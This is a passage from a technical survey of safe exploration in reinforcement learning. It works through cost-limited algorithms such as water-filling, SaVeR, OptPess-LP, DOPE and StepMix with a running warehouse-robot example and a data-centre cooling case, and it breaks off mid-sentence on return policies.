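Random exploration need not be uniform. Zhu and Kveton work out the best way to distribute it when a policy makes a single choice among $K$ actions and the choice has no effect on later ones. Each action $a$ has an unknown average reward $r(a)$ between 0 and 1. The baseline chooses it with probability $\pi_0(a)$, and the data-collection policy, which they call a logging policy, with probability $\pi_e(a)$. They measure the quality of the data by

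$$g(\pi_e) = \max_a \frac{1}{\pi_e(a)}.$$

The action with the lowest probability gets the fewest observations and so the least precise estimate. A lower $g$ means a smaller variance for that estimate.

Their safety condition requires the logging policy to earn at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the baseline's expected reward, whatever the true rewards are:

$$\sum_a \pi_e(a)\,r(a) \;\ge\; \alpha\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,r(a) \quad\text{for every } r.$$

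With no information about the rewards, this is the same as requiring $\pi_e(a) \ge \alpha\,\pi_0(a)$ for each action separately. If one action fell below this minimum, the condition would fail when its reward was 1 and all other rewards were 0. If every action meets its minimum, the reward-weighted sum over actions does too.

Suppose a baseline chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and $\alpha = 0.8$. The minimum probabilities are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, which leaves 0.2 to distribute. Zhu and Kveton's method, called water-filling, adds to whichever action has the lowest probability. It first raises A from 0.08 to 0.24 to match B, which uses 0.16. It then splits the remaining 0.04 equally between A and B, so both end at 0.26.

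| Policy | Action A | Action B | Action C | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 10.00 |
| 80% baseline, 20% uniform | 0.147 | 0.307 | 0.547 | 6.82 |
| Best safe mixture of baseline and uniform | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.480 | 4.88 |
| Water-filling | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.480 | 3.85 |

The second row shows the common industrial practice, which uses some of the exploration on action C even though the baseline already takes C most of the time. The third row shows a policy that follows the baseline only 55% of the time, the smallest share that keeps C at its minimum. Water-filling does better because it gives none of the spare probability to C.

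No other safe policy has a lower $g$. To improve on 3.85, a policy would have to give A and B each a probability above 0.26. That would leave less than 0.48 for C, which would violate the safety condition in the world where only C earns a reward. The same argument works for any number of actions, because water-filling raises some actions to the same lowest probability and leaves the rest at the minimum that safety requires.

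The best uniform mixture is optimal if the baseline's probabilities take at most two different values, or if $\alpha$ is low enough to allow fully uniform exploration. A robot that always takes the outer route uses only the probabilities 1 and 0, so water-filling has no advantage over a uniform mixture with the right weight. The weight still matters, because if the robot tossed a coin between the two routes in one shift out of 21, it would visit the loading bay in only one shift out of 42.

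Zhu and Kveton's condition protects reward, but it can also enforce a cost limit if reward is defined as $1 - \text{cost}/50$, the share of possible damage that the robot avoids. The baseline's certified cost of 8 then gives a reward of at least 0.84, and the cost limit of 10 gives a reward of 0.80. Setting $\alpha$ to $0.80/0.84 = 20/21$ therefore keeps the robot within its limit and frees the same share for exploration as before, one in 21.

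The design matters less with so little probability to redistribute. If the baseline chose among three speeds at the start of each shift with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, water-filling would reduce $g$ from 10 to 7, while the best uniform mixture would reduce it to 8.

### What earlier data add to the design

Past data can make far more exploration possible. Suppose earlier experiments show that the average reward of each of the three actions lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A logging policy may now choose C less often than its old minimum, provided the other actions earn enough to make up for it even in the worst case. Choosing each action a third of the time takes about 0.147 away from C's minimum and adds about 0.347 to the minimums of A and B together. In the worst case, C earns 0.6 and the others earn 0.4, and the policy still meets the condition with room to spare:

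$$0.347\cdot 0.4 - 0.147\cdot 0.6 \approx 0.05 > 0.$$

Uniform exploration is therefore safe, and $g$ falls to 3, the minimum for three actions. In general, Zhu and Kveton find the best policy by solving a linear programme that checks this worst case.

With hundreds of actions, even uniform exploration leaves few observations of each. Zhu and Kveton therefore also describe each action by a short list of features and assume that its reward is a linear function of them, so trying one action provides information about similar ones. All their experiments on data collection test this version, which they call SafeOD, rather than simple water-filling.

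An experiment compared SafeOD with two alternatives on 50 randomly generated problems with 100 actions, four features and $\alpha = 0.9$. A design that ignored safety gave precise estimates but broke the safety condition. A mixture of 90% baseline and 10% uniform exploration met the condition, but its estimates were less precise, and the action that looked best afterwards was further from the true best. SafeOD met the condition and gave better estimates than the mixture.

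The results were similar when the actions were images of handwritten digits and the reward depended on which digit an image showed. SafeOD was nearly as precise as the unsafe design, which Zhu and Kveton take as a sign that adding safety may sacrifice little precision in practice. Both experiments simulated one-step choices and took the set of plausible rewards as given. If a robot's engineers drew that set too narrowly, the design would no longer guarantee safety.

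Zhu and Kveton also apply the idea repeatedly, in a phased algorithm called SafePE. At the start of each phase, it uses the previous phase's results to calculate a safe logging policy, and at the end it drops the actions that are very probably not the best. The target margin of error halves from one phase to the next. A million rounds contain at most about 21 phases, and within each phase the algorithm takes all its trials of one action together, so it switches actions at most $K+1$ times. Earlier safe algorithms might change policy in nearly every round. Having few changes helps when someone has to approve each one. However, SafePE's guarantee covers the total reward so far, so good rounds can offset bad ones.

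### Detours that random steps almost never complete

Methods that randomise single steps are all unlikely to produce a long sequence of new actions. Suppose the way through the loading bay requires five actions in a row that the baseline never takes, and the robot explores with probability 0.1 at each step. Even if every random choice were right, the robot would complete the detour in only $0.1^5$ of its attempts, or one in 100,000. If it also had to pick the right action out of four each time, the figure would be about one in 100 million. At the robot's safe exploration rate, which is only 0.0002 per decision, it would effectively never get through.

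After one random turn towards the bay, the baseline steers the robot back to its usual route, so the data cover situations a step or two away from what the robot already does. That may be enough to find a better speed or distance from the shelves. A different distribution over the actions, such as water-filling, makes a turn towards the bay more likely at each step, but the robot still needs several such turns in a row to get there.

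Mixing whole shifts doesn't have this problem. An engineer can write the complete detour into the exploratory policy, and the robot attempts it every time the draw selects that policy, which is about once a week. This only works if someone already knows which detour is worth trying. It also gives the robot more time to do damage, because the robot keeps following a bad script, whereas after a single random turn the baseline usually takes over again at the next decision.

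### Collecting data to judge one candidate

Sometimes the operator already has a candidate policy, perhaps one trained on old logs, and only wants to estimate how well it performs. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) addresses which data to collect to make that estimate as accurate as possible while keeping collection safe.

Even if the candidate policy is safe to run, collecting data with a different policy usually gives a more accurate estimate of the candidate's average reward. In a one-step problem, the most accurate estimate comes from trying each action in proportion to how often the candidate would take it multiplied by the standard deviation of its reward. Suppose the candidate uses two aisles equally often, and the number of bins per shift has a standard deviation of 2 in one aisle and 6 in the other. With 100 shifts divided equally, the estimate of the candidate's average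 has a variance of 0.20. With 25 shifts in the steady aisle and 75 in the variable one, the variance falls to 0.16, so the same accuracy takes a fifth less data. When actions change the state, the calculation must also include the variation in what follows each action.

SaVeR, their algorithm, estimates these quantities as it goes and keeps a running safety account. The account works like the budget of Wu and colleagues, but it counts a safety score, where higher is better, instead of reward. Over $K$ episodes, the algorithm follows three rules:

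- If the account is negative, run the baseline.
- If the account is not negative and this is one of the first $\sqrt{K}$ episodes, run a policy that explores widely, to learn how safe each action is.
- Otherwise, collect the data that most reduce the error in the candidate's estimated reward.

The account uses cautious estimates, but the algorithm checks it only between episodes, so one bad episode can push it below zero before the algorithm switches to the baseline.

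The most informative action may also be the least safe. Mukherjee and colleagues construct an example in which the baseline has a safety score of 0.5 and a very predictable reward, while another action has a safety score of zero and a reward with 250 times the variance. If the total score may fall at most 10% below the baseline's, each trial of that action again requires nine baseline rounds beforehand. They prove that in this example no algorithm can stay safe and also approach the accuracy of the best unconstrained sampling at the rate they aim for. The operator could face the same problem with a loading bay that is both dangerous and unpredictable.

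Where the problem is less extreme, they prove that SaVeR soon becomes nearly as accurate as a safe algorithm that knows in advance how much each action's results vary. After $n$ steps, the gap between them shrinks roughly as $n^{-3/2}$, faster than the $1/n$ rate they give for simply running the candidate policy.

In simulations, SaVeR had a lower error than an algorithm that ran the candidate whenever the safety account allowed, including in a small grid world that did not meet the conditions of the proofs. Both algorithms stayed within the constraint, but SaVeR wasted fewer episodes on the baseline. SaVeR assumes that the learner already knows how likely each action is to lead to each state. A warehouse operator may know this for the aisles but probably not for a loading bay full of forklifts.

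### A data centre in 2018

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) wanted to control the temperature and air pressure on the server floor of a large Google data centre by adjusting the fan and water valve in each of dozens of cooling units. Simple local controllers already ran these units safely. The team couldn't try arbitrary settings because excessive heat could damage the servers.

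The existing controllers had produced plenty of logs, but the logs were uninformative because the controllers kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water. A model trained on those logs could learn that offset without learning how the fans and valves affected the air.

The team therefore had each fan and valve follow a random walk for three hours. Every 30 seconds, the new setting was

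$$u_{t+1} = \max\!\big(u_{\min},\, \min(u_{\max},\, u_t + v_t)\big), \qquad v_t \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta).$$

The range from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$ came from settings in the historical data, and $\Delta$ limited each change because large swings can wear out the hardware. Without historical data, the paper suggests starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

A random walk also partly avoids the problem of the five-step detour. Each change starts from the previous setting instead of the old controller's choice, so small steps can add up. After 100 steps, a setting has typically moved about six times $\Delta$ from where it started, unless it has reached the edge of its range. But the limits apply to each fan and valve separately, so they don't by themselves rule out a bad combination, such as too many fans near their minimum at once. Lazic and colleagues relied on the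 historical ranges and gave no formal bound on the probability of overheating.

They then built three linear models of the server floor, each from different data, and ran a controller on each for about a day. To compare costs fairly, they counted only the times and places where temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| Training data | Average cost of power and water (relative units) |
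|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110.2 |
| 1 week of logs from the old controllers | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of acting on the best model so far, without deliberate exploration | 140.4 |

Three hours of exploration produced a cheaper controller than 56 times as much ordinary data, but the difference was small. Over all times, not only those near the targets, their average costs were 115.9 and 116.6. Each controller also ran for only about a day, in conditions the team could not hold constant. The much higher cost in the last row is better evidence that a controller that always does what currently looks best can fail to collect the data it needs.

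Lazic and colleagues estimated that their approach could cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9% compared with the existing controllers, but noted that a precise figure would require longer experiments. The existing controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded.

Later work has extended this approach to other buildings. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reuses the random walk as a baseline for exploration in building control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports live trials at two sites outside Google's data centres, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that system explored only occasionally and returned control to the building's existing rules whenever it found no safe action. The survey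 also notes that the evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

Operators of critical cooling plants still have reason to be cautious. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that standard reinforcement learning lacks the safety guarantees these plants need and often requires an unsafe exploration phase. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) instead uses a year of detailed records from the Frontier supercomputer to look for small changes that engineers can check one by one.

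## Keeping every episode within the limit while learning

A fixed batch limits the robot to one trip through the loading bay in 21 shifts, however well the first trips go. An adaptive learner can immediately use the evidence from those trips to decide how often the robot should go again.

Several algorithms learn this way while keeping the expected cost of every episode within the limit, with a probability the operator chooses in advance. Their proofs cover only small, finite environments, but also give an idea of how much the limit slows learning.

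### Pessimism about cost, optimism about reward

OptPess-LP is the algorithm for which Liu and colleagues proved that one known, strictly safe policy is enough to avoid violations. The learner judges cost pessimistically, by the least favourable value that the data allow, and reward optimistically, by the most favourable. Before and after each episode it goes through the same steps:

1. Use all past trials of each action in each state to estimate its average reward, its average cost and the probability of each next state.
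2. Work out a margin of error $\beta = \sqrt{Z/N}$ for each action in each state, where $N$ is the number of trials and $Z$ depends on the size of the problem and the required confidence.
3. Add $(1+HS)\beta$ to each estimated cost, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $S$ the number of states. This gives the pessimistic cost.
4. Add up the baseline's pessimistic cost over an episode. If the total isn't below the midpoint between the baseline's known cost and the limit, run the baseline and skip to step 7.
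5. Otherwise, keep every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most $d$.
6. Add a bonus to each estimated reward, larger for actions with fewer trials, and choose the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those kept. A linear programme finds it without checking policies one by one.
7. Run the chosen policy for one episode, add the results to the data and start again.

For the robot, the midpoint in step 4 is 8 units. The learner runs the baseline until its pessimistic estimate for a baseline shift, based on its own records, is below 8 units. That leaves at least 2 units for trying something else.

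Step 3 adds many margins instead of one because the learner may also be wrong about where an action leads, and could then misjudge the cost of every remaining step. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the true values lie within their margins in every episode. When they do, a policy's true expected cost is never higher than its pessimistic cost, so every policy that passes step 5 is safe.

The learner starts with no trials of the loading bay, so its pessimistic cost there is very high. But step 5 also allows policies that choose at random, and one that enters the bay rarely enough can pass. The bonus in step 6 encourages the learner to pick such a policy, and each trip then reduces the margin of error. If loading-bay shifts average 8 units, the permitted share of trips grows until the robot can go that way every time. If they average 30, the share levels off at one shift in six, the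 highest safe share.

Liu and colleagues assume that the learner knows the baseline's exact expected cost, but relax this assumption in an appendix. An operator who has only an upper bound, such as the certified 8 units, can use that bound in step 4. Policies that pass the check in step 5 are still safe, because the check doesn't depend on the baseline's cost.

### Smaller margins of error

The margins in OptPess-LP are so wide that the learner may hardly ever leave the baseline. One example is a toy warehouse with ten locations, four actions and ten steps per shift, where each step costs at most 1 unit and the baseline has a slack of 2. If the operator wants 95% confidence over 100 million shifts, Liu and colleagues' formulas require about 33 million baseline shifts before the learner may try anything else, even if the baseline follows the same path every time. The formulas then assign an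 untried action a cost of about 576 units, although its real cost can't exceed 1, so at first the learner may try such an action in fewer than 1 in 500 shifts.

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in an implementation of OptPess-LP. The algorithm's regret grew linearly with the number of episodes for a long time, because its cost estimates were so pessimistic that it used the baseline policy for long stretches.

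Their own algorithm, DOPE, accounts for how predictable each action's results have been. If an action always leads to the same place, the margin for its next state shrinks roughly as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$. In the toy warehouse, where the baseline is perfectly predictable, DOPE's margins would become small enough about 200 times sooner, but this would still take about 162,000 shifts, or 148 years at three shifts a day.

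DOPE adds a second kind of optimism by choosing, along with the policy, the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow. This makes little-known parts of the environment more attractive. The pessimistic costs are high enough to keep the policy safe even if those probabilities are wrong. In simulations, DOPE easily outperformed the earlier methods that Bura and colleagues tested.

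*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces the margins further with an algorithm called DOPE+. DOPE's margins allow for a surprise at every step that changes the cost of the rest of the episode by the maximum amount. But the total cost of an episode is limited, so such large surprises can't keep happening. DOPE+ uses this fact to replace a factor of $2H$ in the main part of the margin with $8\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The new factor is smaller only if an episode has more than 16 steps. For the robot's 200 decisions, it is about 113 instead of 400. The new margin also adds terms with very large constants, which become negligible only after a great many trials.

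Yu and colleagues also found a minor flaw in DOPE. Its proof assumes that the margins never grow as data come in, but they occasionally can. Making the margins slightly larger repairs the proof.

### Two variations on the loop

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents StepMix, an algorithm that limits lost reward instead of cost. The expected reward of every episode must stay above a threshold set slightly below the baseline's expected reward. Before each episode, StepMix finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate. It then blends that policy with the baseline, step by step, until the pessimistic estimate of the blend's reward is high enough. StepMix doesn't require the baseline's expected reward as an input, and a large enough dataset from an unknown safe policy can replace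 the baseline itself.

SWEET, from Huang and colleagues, explores without a reward. Among the policies that pass the safety check, it runs the one with the most uncertain outcome, and stops when that uncertainty is small. The operator can then choose a reward and a cost limit, and the learner computes a good policy for them without further exploration.

This second phase may need a policy that was too risky to run on its own during exploration. SWEET can still learn about that policy by mixing it with the baseline. Because of how Huang and colleagues measure uncertainty, a policy's uncertainty is at most the mixture's uncertainty divided by the policy's share of the mixture. If the risky policy makes up one episode in 11, its uncertainty is at most 11 times the mixture's.

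The table compares the guarantees. It omits constant and logarithmic factors and, for the three cost-limited regret bounds, terms that don't grow with the number of episodes.

| Method | Limit in every learning episode | What the learner has to know | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method without a limit | None | Nothing | Regret of at least $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ in the worst case |
| OptPess-LP | Expected cost at most $d$ | The baseline and its expected cost | Regret of $\frac{H^3}{\kappa}\sqrt{S^3AK}$ |
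| DOPE | Expected cost at most $d$ | The baseline and its expected cost | Regret of $\frac{H^3}{\kappa}\sqrt{S^2AK}$ |
| DOPE+ | Expected cost at most $d$ | The baseline and its expected cost | Regret of $\frac{H^{2.5}}{\kappa}\sqrt{S^2AK}$ |
| StepMix | Expected reward at most $\kappa_r$ below the baseline's | The threshold, and the baseline or enough data from a safe policy | Regret of $\sqrt{H^3SAK}+\frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa_r^2}$ |
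| SWEET | Expected cost at most $d$ | The baseline and a minimum for its slack | $\frac{HS^2A}{\zeta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$ exploratory episodes |

Here $A$ is the number of actions, $K$ the number of episodes and $\kappa$ the baseline's slack. $\Delta_0$ is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the baseline. $\varepsilon$ is how far the final policy may fall short of the best safe one. $\zeta$ is the limit minus the lowest expected cost of any policy, so it is at least $\kappa$. Costs and rewards are at most 1 per step, except in SWEET's row, where they are at most 1 per episode. That row also assumes the limit stays the same after exploration.

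### Does the limit slow learning?

Part of the gap in regret bounds between the cost-limited methods and learning without a limit may exist only because the proofs are loose. If the slack $\kappa$ had its maximum value, $H$, the bound for DOPE+ would be only $\sqrt{S}$ times the minimum regret without a limit. The other factor in the gap is $H/\kappa$, which is 5 in the toy warehouse.

This dependence on slack comes from the way the learner has to dilute a promising policy. Imagine a third warehouse, where loading-bay shifts average exactly 10 units and deliver 30 bins. The best safe policy always goes through the bay. But as long as the learner's pessimistic estimate for the bay is 11 units, it can go there in only four shifts out of five, because

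$$\tfrac{1}{5}\cdot 6+\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot 11 = 10.$$

It then delivers 28 bins per shift on average, 2 fewer than the best policy. If the baseline cost 8 units instead of 6, the share would drop to two thirds and the loss would rise to 3.3 bins.

In general, if the estimate for the bay is $P$ units too high and the baseline's cost is known, the learner can take the bay in a fraction $\kappa/(\kappa+P)$ of shifts. When $P$ is small, the loss is roughly proportional to $P/\kappa$, so halving the slack $\kappa$ roughly doubles the loss. $P$ shrinks with more data but never reaches zero, so the learner always loses a little.

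In a warehouse where loading-bay shifts average 8 units, the loss eventually stops, because the learner can choose the loading bay every time once $P$ is below 2 units. A limit therefore slows learning permanently only if the best policy is at or very near the limit.

With StepMix's constraint, the best policy is never that close to the limit. Suppose the baseline delivers 20 bins and the operator requires at least 18. The learner could choose the baseline, so the best policy delivers at least 20 bins, which is at least 2 more than required. Once the margin of error is below 2 bins, the requirement no longer restricts the learner. This is why the permitted loss $\kappa_r$ appears only in a separate, fixed term of StepMix's bound, whereas $\kappa$ divides the growing term for OptPess-LP and DOPE.

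StepMix thus achieves its better bound under an easier constraint. An operator can't use it to enforce the damage limit by defining reward as avoided damage, as in the earlier design for one-step choices. StepMix would then maximise avoided damage, which the robot does best by staying on its dock.

Its fixed term can also be large. Halving the permitted loss quadruples this term, and the growing term then takes 16 times as many episodes to overtake it. The fixed term is $1+\Delta_0/\kappa_r$ times a lower bound proved for a looser constraint, under which good episodes may offset bad ones. Li and colleagues describe the difference as a small constant factor, but it depends on the permitted loss. If the baseline delivers 10 bins fewer than the best policy, the ratio is 6 when the operator allows a loss of 2 bins and 21 when the operator allows only half a bin.

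The distance between the best choice and the limit also matters in simpler problems. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a bandit problem in which each action is a list of numbers. The loss and the constraint are linear functions of the action and depend on the same unknown quantities. The algorithm first takes random actions from a small set that is safe whatever those quantities are. It then uses the results to find a larger safe set and chooses optimistically from it.

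If the best safe action lies a known distance inside the limit, a long enough first phase ensures that the larger set contains it. The required length grows as one over the distance squared. Regret over $T$ rounds then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, as it would without a constraint. If the distance is zero or unknown, the proven bound on regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million rounds. Amani and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this faster growth. In simulation, a version that estimates the distance during the first phase did better than one that assumes it is zero, but they give no separate proof for it.

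OptPess-LP's bound still grows as $\sqrt{K}$ when the best policy lies on the limit, because the algorithm's reward bonus includes a term proportional to $1/\kappa$. This term raises the estimated reward of a diluted version of the best policy to at least the true reward of the full version, so the learner keeps collecting the data it needs to use more of the best policy. The slack therefore affects the size of the bound but not how fast it grows with the number of episodes.

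### SWEET's claim of nearly no extra samples

Huang and colleagues conclude that safety hardly increases the number of samples needed for exploration without reward. To compare SWEET with learning without a limit, they set $\zeta$ and $\kappa$ to 1, their maximum. The bound then becomes $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the best known result. With a real limit, the bound scales the same way with the number of states, actions and steps and with the required accuracy. They are therefore treating $\zeta$ and $\kappa$ as constants, although these can greatly affect the bound.

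Dividing the robot's costs by 50 puts them on SWEET's scale. A robot parked on its dock incurs zero cost, so $\zeta = 10/50 = 0.2$, and the slack is $\kappa = 4/50 = 0.08$. The main term of the bound is then $1/0.2^4 = 625$ times as large as without a limit. If the operator needed the limit only during exploration, the factor would be 25. These are upper bounds, so a real learner might need far fewer extra episodes, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

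The baseline's slack appears only in the $1/\kappa^2$ term, which stays the same when the operator asks for more accuracy. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that term is less than 2% of the robot's total, so a baseline with more slack would hardly reduce the bound.

Slack matters more in a second version of SWEET, designed for large environments whose behaviour depends on a few unknown features. In this version, the learner takes random actions with probability $\kappa/6$ at up to two steps of an episode, which adds at most a third of the slack to the expected cost. With a smaller slack, the learner can take these random actions less often, and the main term of the bound includes a further factor of $1/\kappa^2$.

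### When "zero violation" covers only the final policy

The bounds in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* are for finding a good policy, and they distinguish two cases. If the final policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$, the learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, about as many as without a limit. If the final policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number rises to

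$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

The second bound is $H^2/\zeta^2$ times the first. The learner has to aim a little below the limit to be sure of meeting it despite errors in its estimates. The paper shows that lowering the target by $m$ units reduces the best achievable reward by at most $mH/\zeta$. To lose no more than about $\varepsilon$, the learner can lower its target by only about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$, so it has to estimate costs that precisely. For the first bound, a precision of $\varepsilon$ is enough. An estimate that is ten times as precise takes a hundred times as much data, so the number of episodes increases by a factor of $(H/\zeta)^2$.

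For the robot, suppose that no single decision has a cost above 1 unit, as the paper requires. With 200 decisions and $\zeta = 10$, the strict case needs $20^2 = 400$ times as many episodes as the case that allows small violations. If the operator tightened the limit from 10 units to 5, $\zeta$ would fall to 5, because the parked robot still has zero cost. The strict bound would then quadruple, to 1,600 times the other bound. Improving the baseline would make no difference, because $\zeta$ depends on the safest possible policy.

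In the paper, "zero violation" applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns. While learning, the algorithm uses optimistic cost estimates, which are low for untried routes. Its initial estimate is zero for every policy, so any policy can appear to meet the limit in the first episode. The algorithm tightens the limit by $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$, but for the robot with $\varepsilon = 1$ this only reduces the target from 10 to 9.975 units.

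The learner may therefore run many unsafe policies, as long as safe episodes offset them by the end. The policy it returns is a random draw from all the policies used during learning. The expected cost averaged over that draw is within the limit, but the draw may select one of the early, dangerous policies. OptPess-LP and DOPE are therefore better choices for an operator who needs each episode to be safe, even though their bounds are worse.

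The strict bound still helps explain why a limit slows learning. It matches a known lower bound for learners that can test any action in any state through a simulator, where exploration does no harm. So even a learner that doesn't have to explore cautiously needs extra data to make sure its final policy is within the limit.

### A limit that speeds up learning

In one kind of control problem, a limit can produce better data. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, consider systems such as a room that a controller has to keep near a target temperature with little energy. If $x_t$ is the distance from the target and $u_t$ the amount of heating or cooling, then

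$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is random noise and the learner doesn't know $a$ or $b$. The limit applies to the expected next temperature, which must stay within a fixed range at every step.

Without the limit, the best controller responds in proportion to the deviation, $u_t = -Kx_t$. The next state is $(a-bK)x_t + w_t$, so the data determine only the combination $a-bK$, and the learner can't estimate $a$ and $b$ separately. The old cooling controllers in Google's data centre produced uninformative logs for a similar reason. With the limit, the controller sometimes has to respond more strongly than usual to keep the expected temperature in range. These stronger responses break the fixed proportion, which helps the learner estimate $a$ and $b$ separately.

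The algorithm begins with about $\sqrt{T}$ steps under a controller known to be safe, with small random changes added. If the noise is large compared with the permitted range, the stronger responses happen often and the learner's error shrinks quickly. If the noise is small, the ordinary proportional controller is almost always safe. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs correction in about 32,000 of a million steps, and each correction adds about 0.03 to the regret, for a total of roughly 1,000. In both cases the regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate even without a limit, whereas earlier methods had a bound of $T^{2/3}$.

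Schiffer and Janson prove this only for systems with a single state variable and a single control. The learner also has to know a range for $a$ and $b$, the distribution of the noise, and a controller that is safe from the start. The limits apply to the expected temperature, so a sudden draught can still push the actual temperature past them. If the noise has a known maximum, the operator can set tighter limits on the expected temperature to keep the actual temperature within the original ones.

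### Where the guarantees fail

All the methods with a limit in the table depend on the baseline being as safe as the operator believes, unless the learner can find another safe policy in existing data. Suppose the operator enters a cost of 6 for the robot's baseline, but the true cost is 11. OptPess-LP runs the baseline until its pessimistic cost falls below 8. As data accumulate, the pessimistic cost approaches 11, so the algorithm keeps running the baseline and exceeds the limit on every shift. Someone has to compare the measured cost with the assumed one, because the algorithm does not.

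If the baseline sits exactly on the limit, the learner also runs it for good, though without breaking any rule.

The proofs also assume that the environment doesn't change. Suppose the robot has made 5,000 trips through a quiet loading bay at an average cost of 8 units, and then new forklift traffic raises the true cost to 20. After 500 more trips, the average over all the data is only 9.1. Hoeffding's upper bound at 95% confidence is 9.9, so the route still appears safe even though its true cost is twice the limit of 10. The operator could drop old data, but the margins would widen and the robot would have to go back to cautious exploration.

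The learner must also observe everything that affects what happens next. Two situations that look the same to the robot may carry very different risks if a forklift is waiting behind a closed door in only one of them. The learner would treat them as one state and average their risks, which is of little use for a policy that, for some other reason, tends to arrive when the forklift is there.

Finally, the methods need a manageable number of states. If the operator divides the warehouse floor into 1,000 squares and gives the robot four actions, there are 4,000 combinations of square and action to learn about. Most of the algorithms keep separate records for each of the 200 steps in a shift, which raises the total to 800,000. At three shifts a day, the robot would need more than three and a half years to try each one once, even if it never repeated any. A robot that steers by camera may never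 see the same image twice, so it can learn only if experience in one situation also counts as evidence about similar ones.

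## Extending exploration to behaviour not yet known to be safe

If similar behaviour has similar costs, data from safe behaviour can show that some untried behaviour nearby is safe too.

### One safe step at a time

Imagine a quieter warehouse, where the baseline costs only 2 units a shift. The operator can change one setting, $x$, which is how many metres the route cuts into the loading bay. The baseline has $x = 0$, and the limit is still 10. Suppose the engineers know that moving the route by one metre changes its expected cost by at most 4 units. Once the robot has measured the cost $c(z)$ of some setting $z$, any other setting $x$ is safe if

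$$c(z) + 4\,|x - z| \le 10.$$

If the measurements are exact, the robot can work its way into the bay:

| Setting tried (metres) | Measured cost | Distance gained | Safe up to (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | (10 − 2)/4 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | (10 − 5)/4 = 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 3.25 | 8 | (10 − 8)/4 = 0.5 | 3.75 |

The steps get shorter as the cost approaches the limit. If the true cost reaches 10 at 4 metres, the robot gets ever closer to 4 metres but never passes it.

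Now suppose forklifts turn between 4 and 6 metres, which keeps the cost there above 10, and that the cost falls to 8 at 7 metres. A route at 7 metres would be safe, but the robot never finds this out. Each measurement shows that an unbroken stretch of settings on either side of it is safe, and that stretch always ends before the first unsafe setting, so no series of measurements can get past the unsafe settings.

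Changing a second setting, speed, may offer a way round. At half speed, the cost might stay below 10 all the way in, so the robot could drive in slowly and speed up once it reached 7 metres. If the limit applies to the expected cost before a random draw, the robot could instead go straight to 7 metres with probability $\tfrac{1}{6}$ on each shift. No shift costs more than 50 units, so the expected cost would be at most $\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 50 = 10$. This second option is ruled out if the limit must also hold after the draw.

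### Confidence bands instead of a fixed slope

Real measurements are noisy, and a slope that holds everywhere is often much too steep for most places. Many methods therefore use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. Before there are any data, it covers all curves of a certain smoothness. Each measurement then makes the curves that pass close to it more likely. At any setting $x$, the curves have a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and if $\beta$ is large enough, the true cost very probably lies in the band

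$$\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x) \;\le\; c(x) \;\le\; \mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x).$$

The robot may try any setting where the top of the band is at most 10. A setting is almost certainly unsafe if the bottom of the band is above 10. For any other setting, more data could show whether it is safe.

A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the costs of two settings are related. In a common version, the correlation between settings $x$ and $z$ is $\exp(-(x-z)^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is the length scale. Suppose that before measuring anything, the operator expects a cost of 10 at every setting, with a standard deviation of 5, and uses $\beta = 2$. With a length scale of 3 metres, an exact measurement of 2 at the baseline certifies every setting up to 2.1 metres. Measuring a cost of 5 at 2 metres then extends this to 3.2 metres, about the same as with the fixed slope. With a length scale of 6 metres,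 the baseline measurement alone would certify settings up to 4.2 metres, which is among the forklifts.

### The way back

A robot exploring new states needs to be able to return from them as well as reach them safely. It might roll safely down a ramp that is too steep for it to climb back up, and would then collect no more data until somebody fetched it.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this with learning to fly a model helicopter. A sensible beginner stays low enough that the helicopter would still land safely if its engine were shut down. They accept an exploratory policy only if the agent could get home with at least some chosen probability $p$ when recalled at a random time $T$. For some return policy $\pi_r$,

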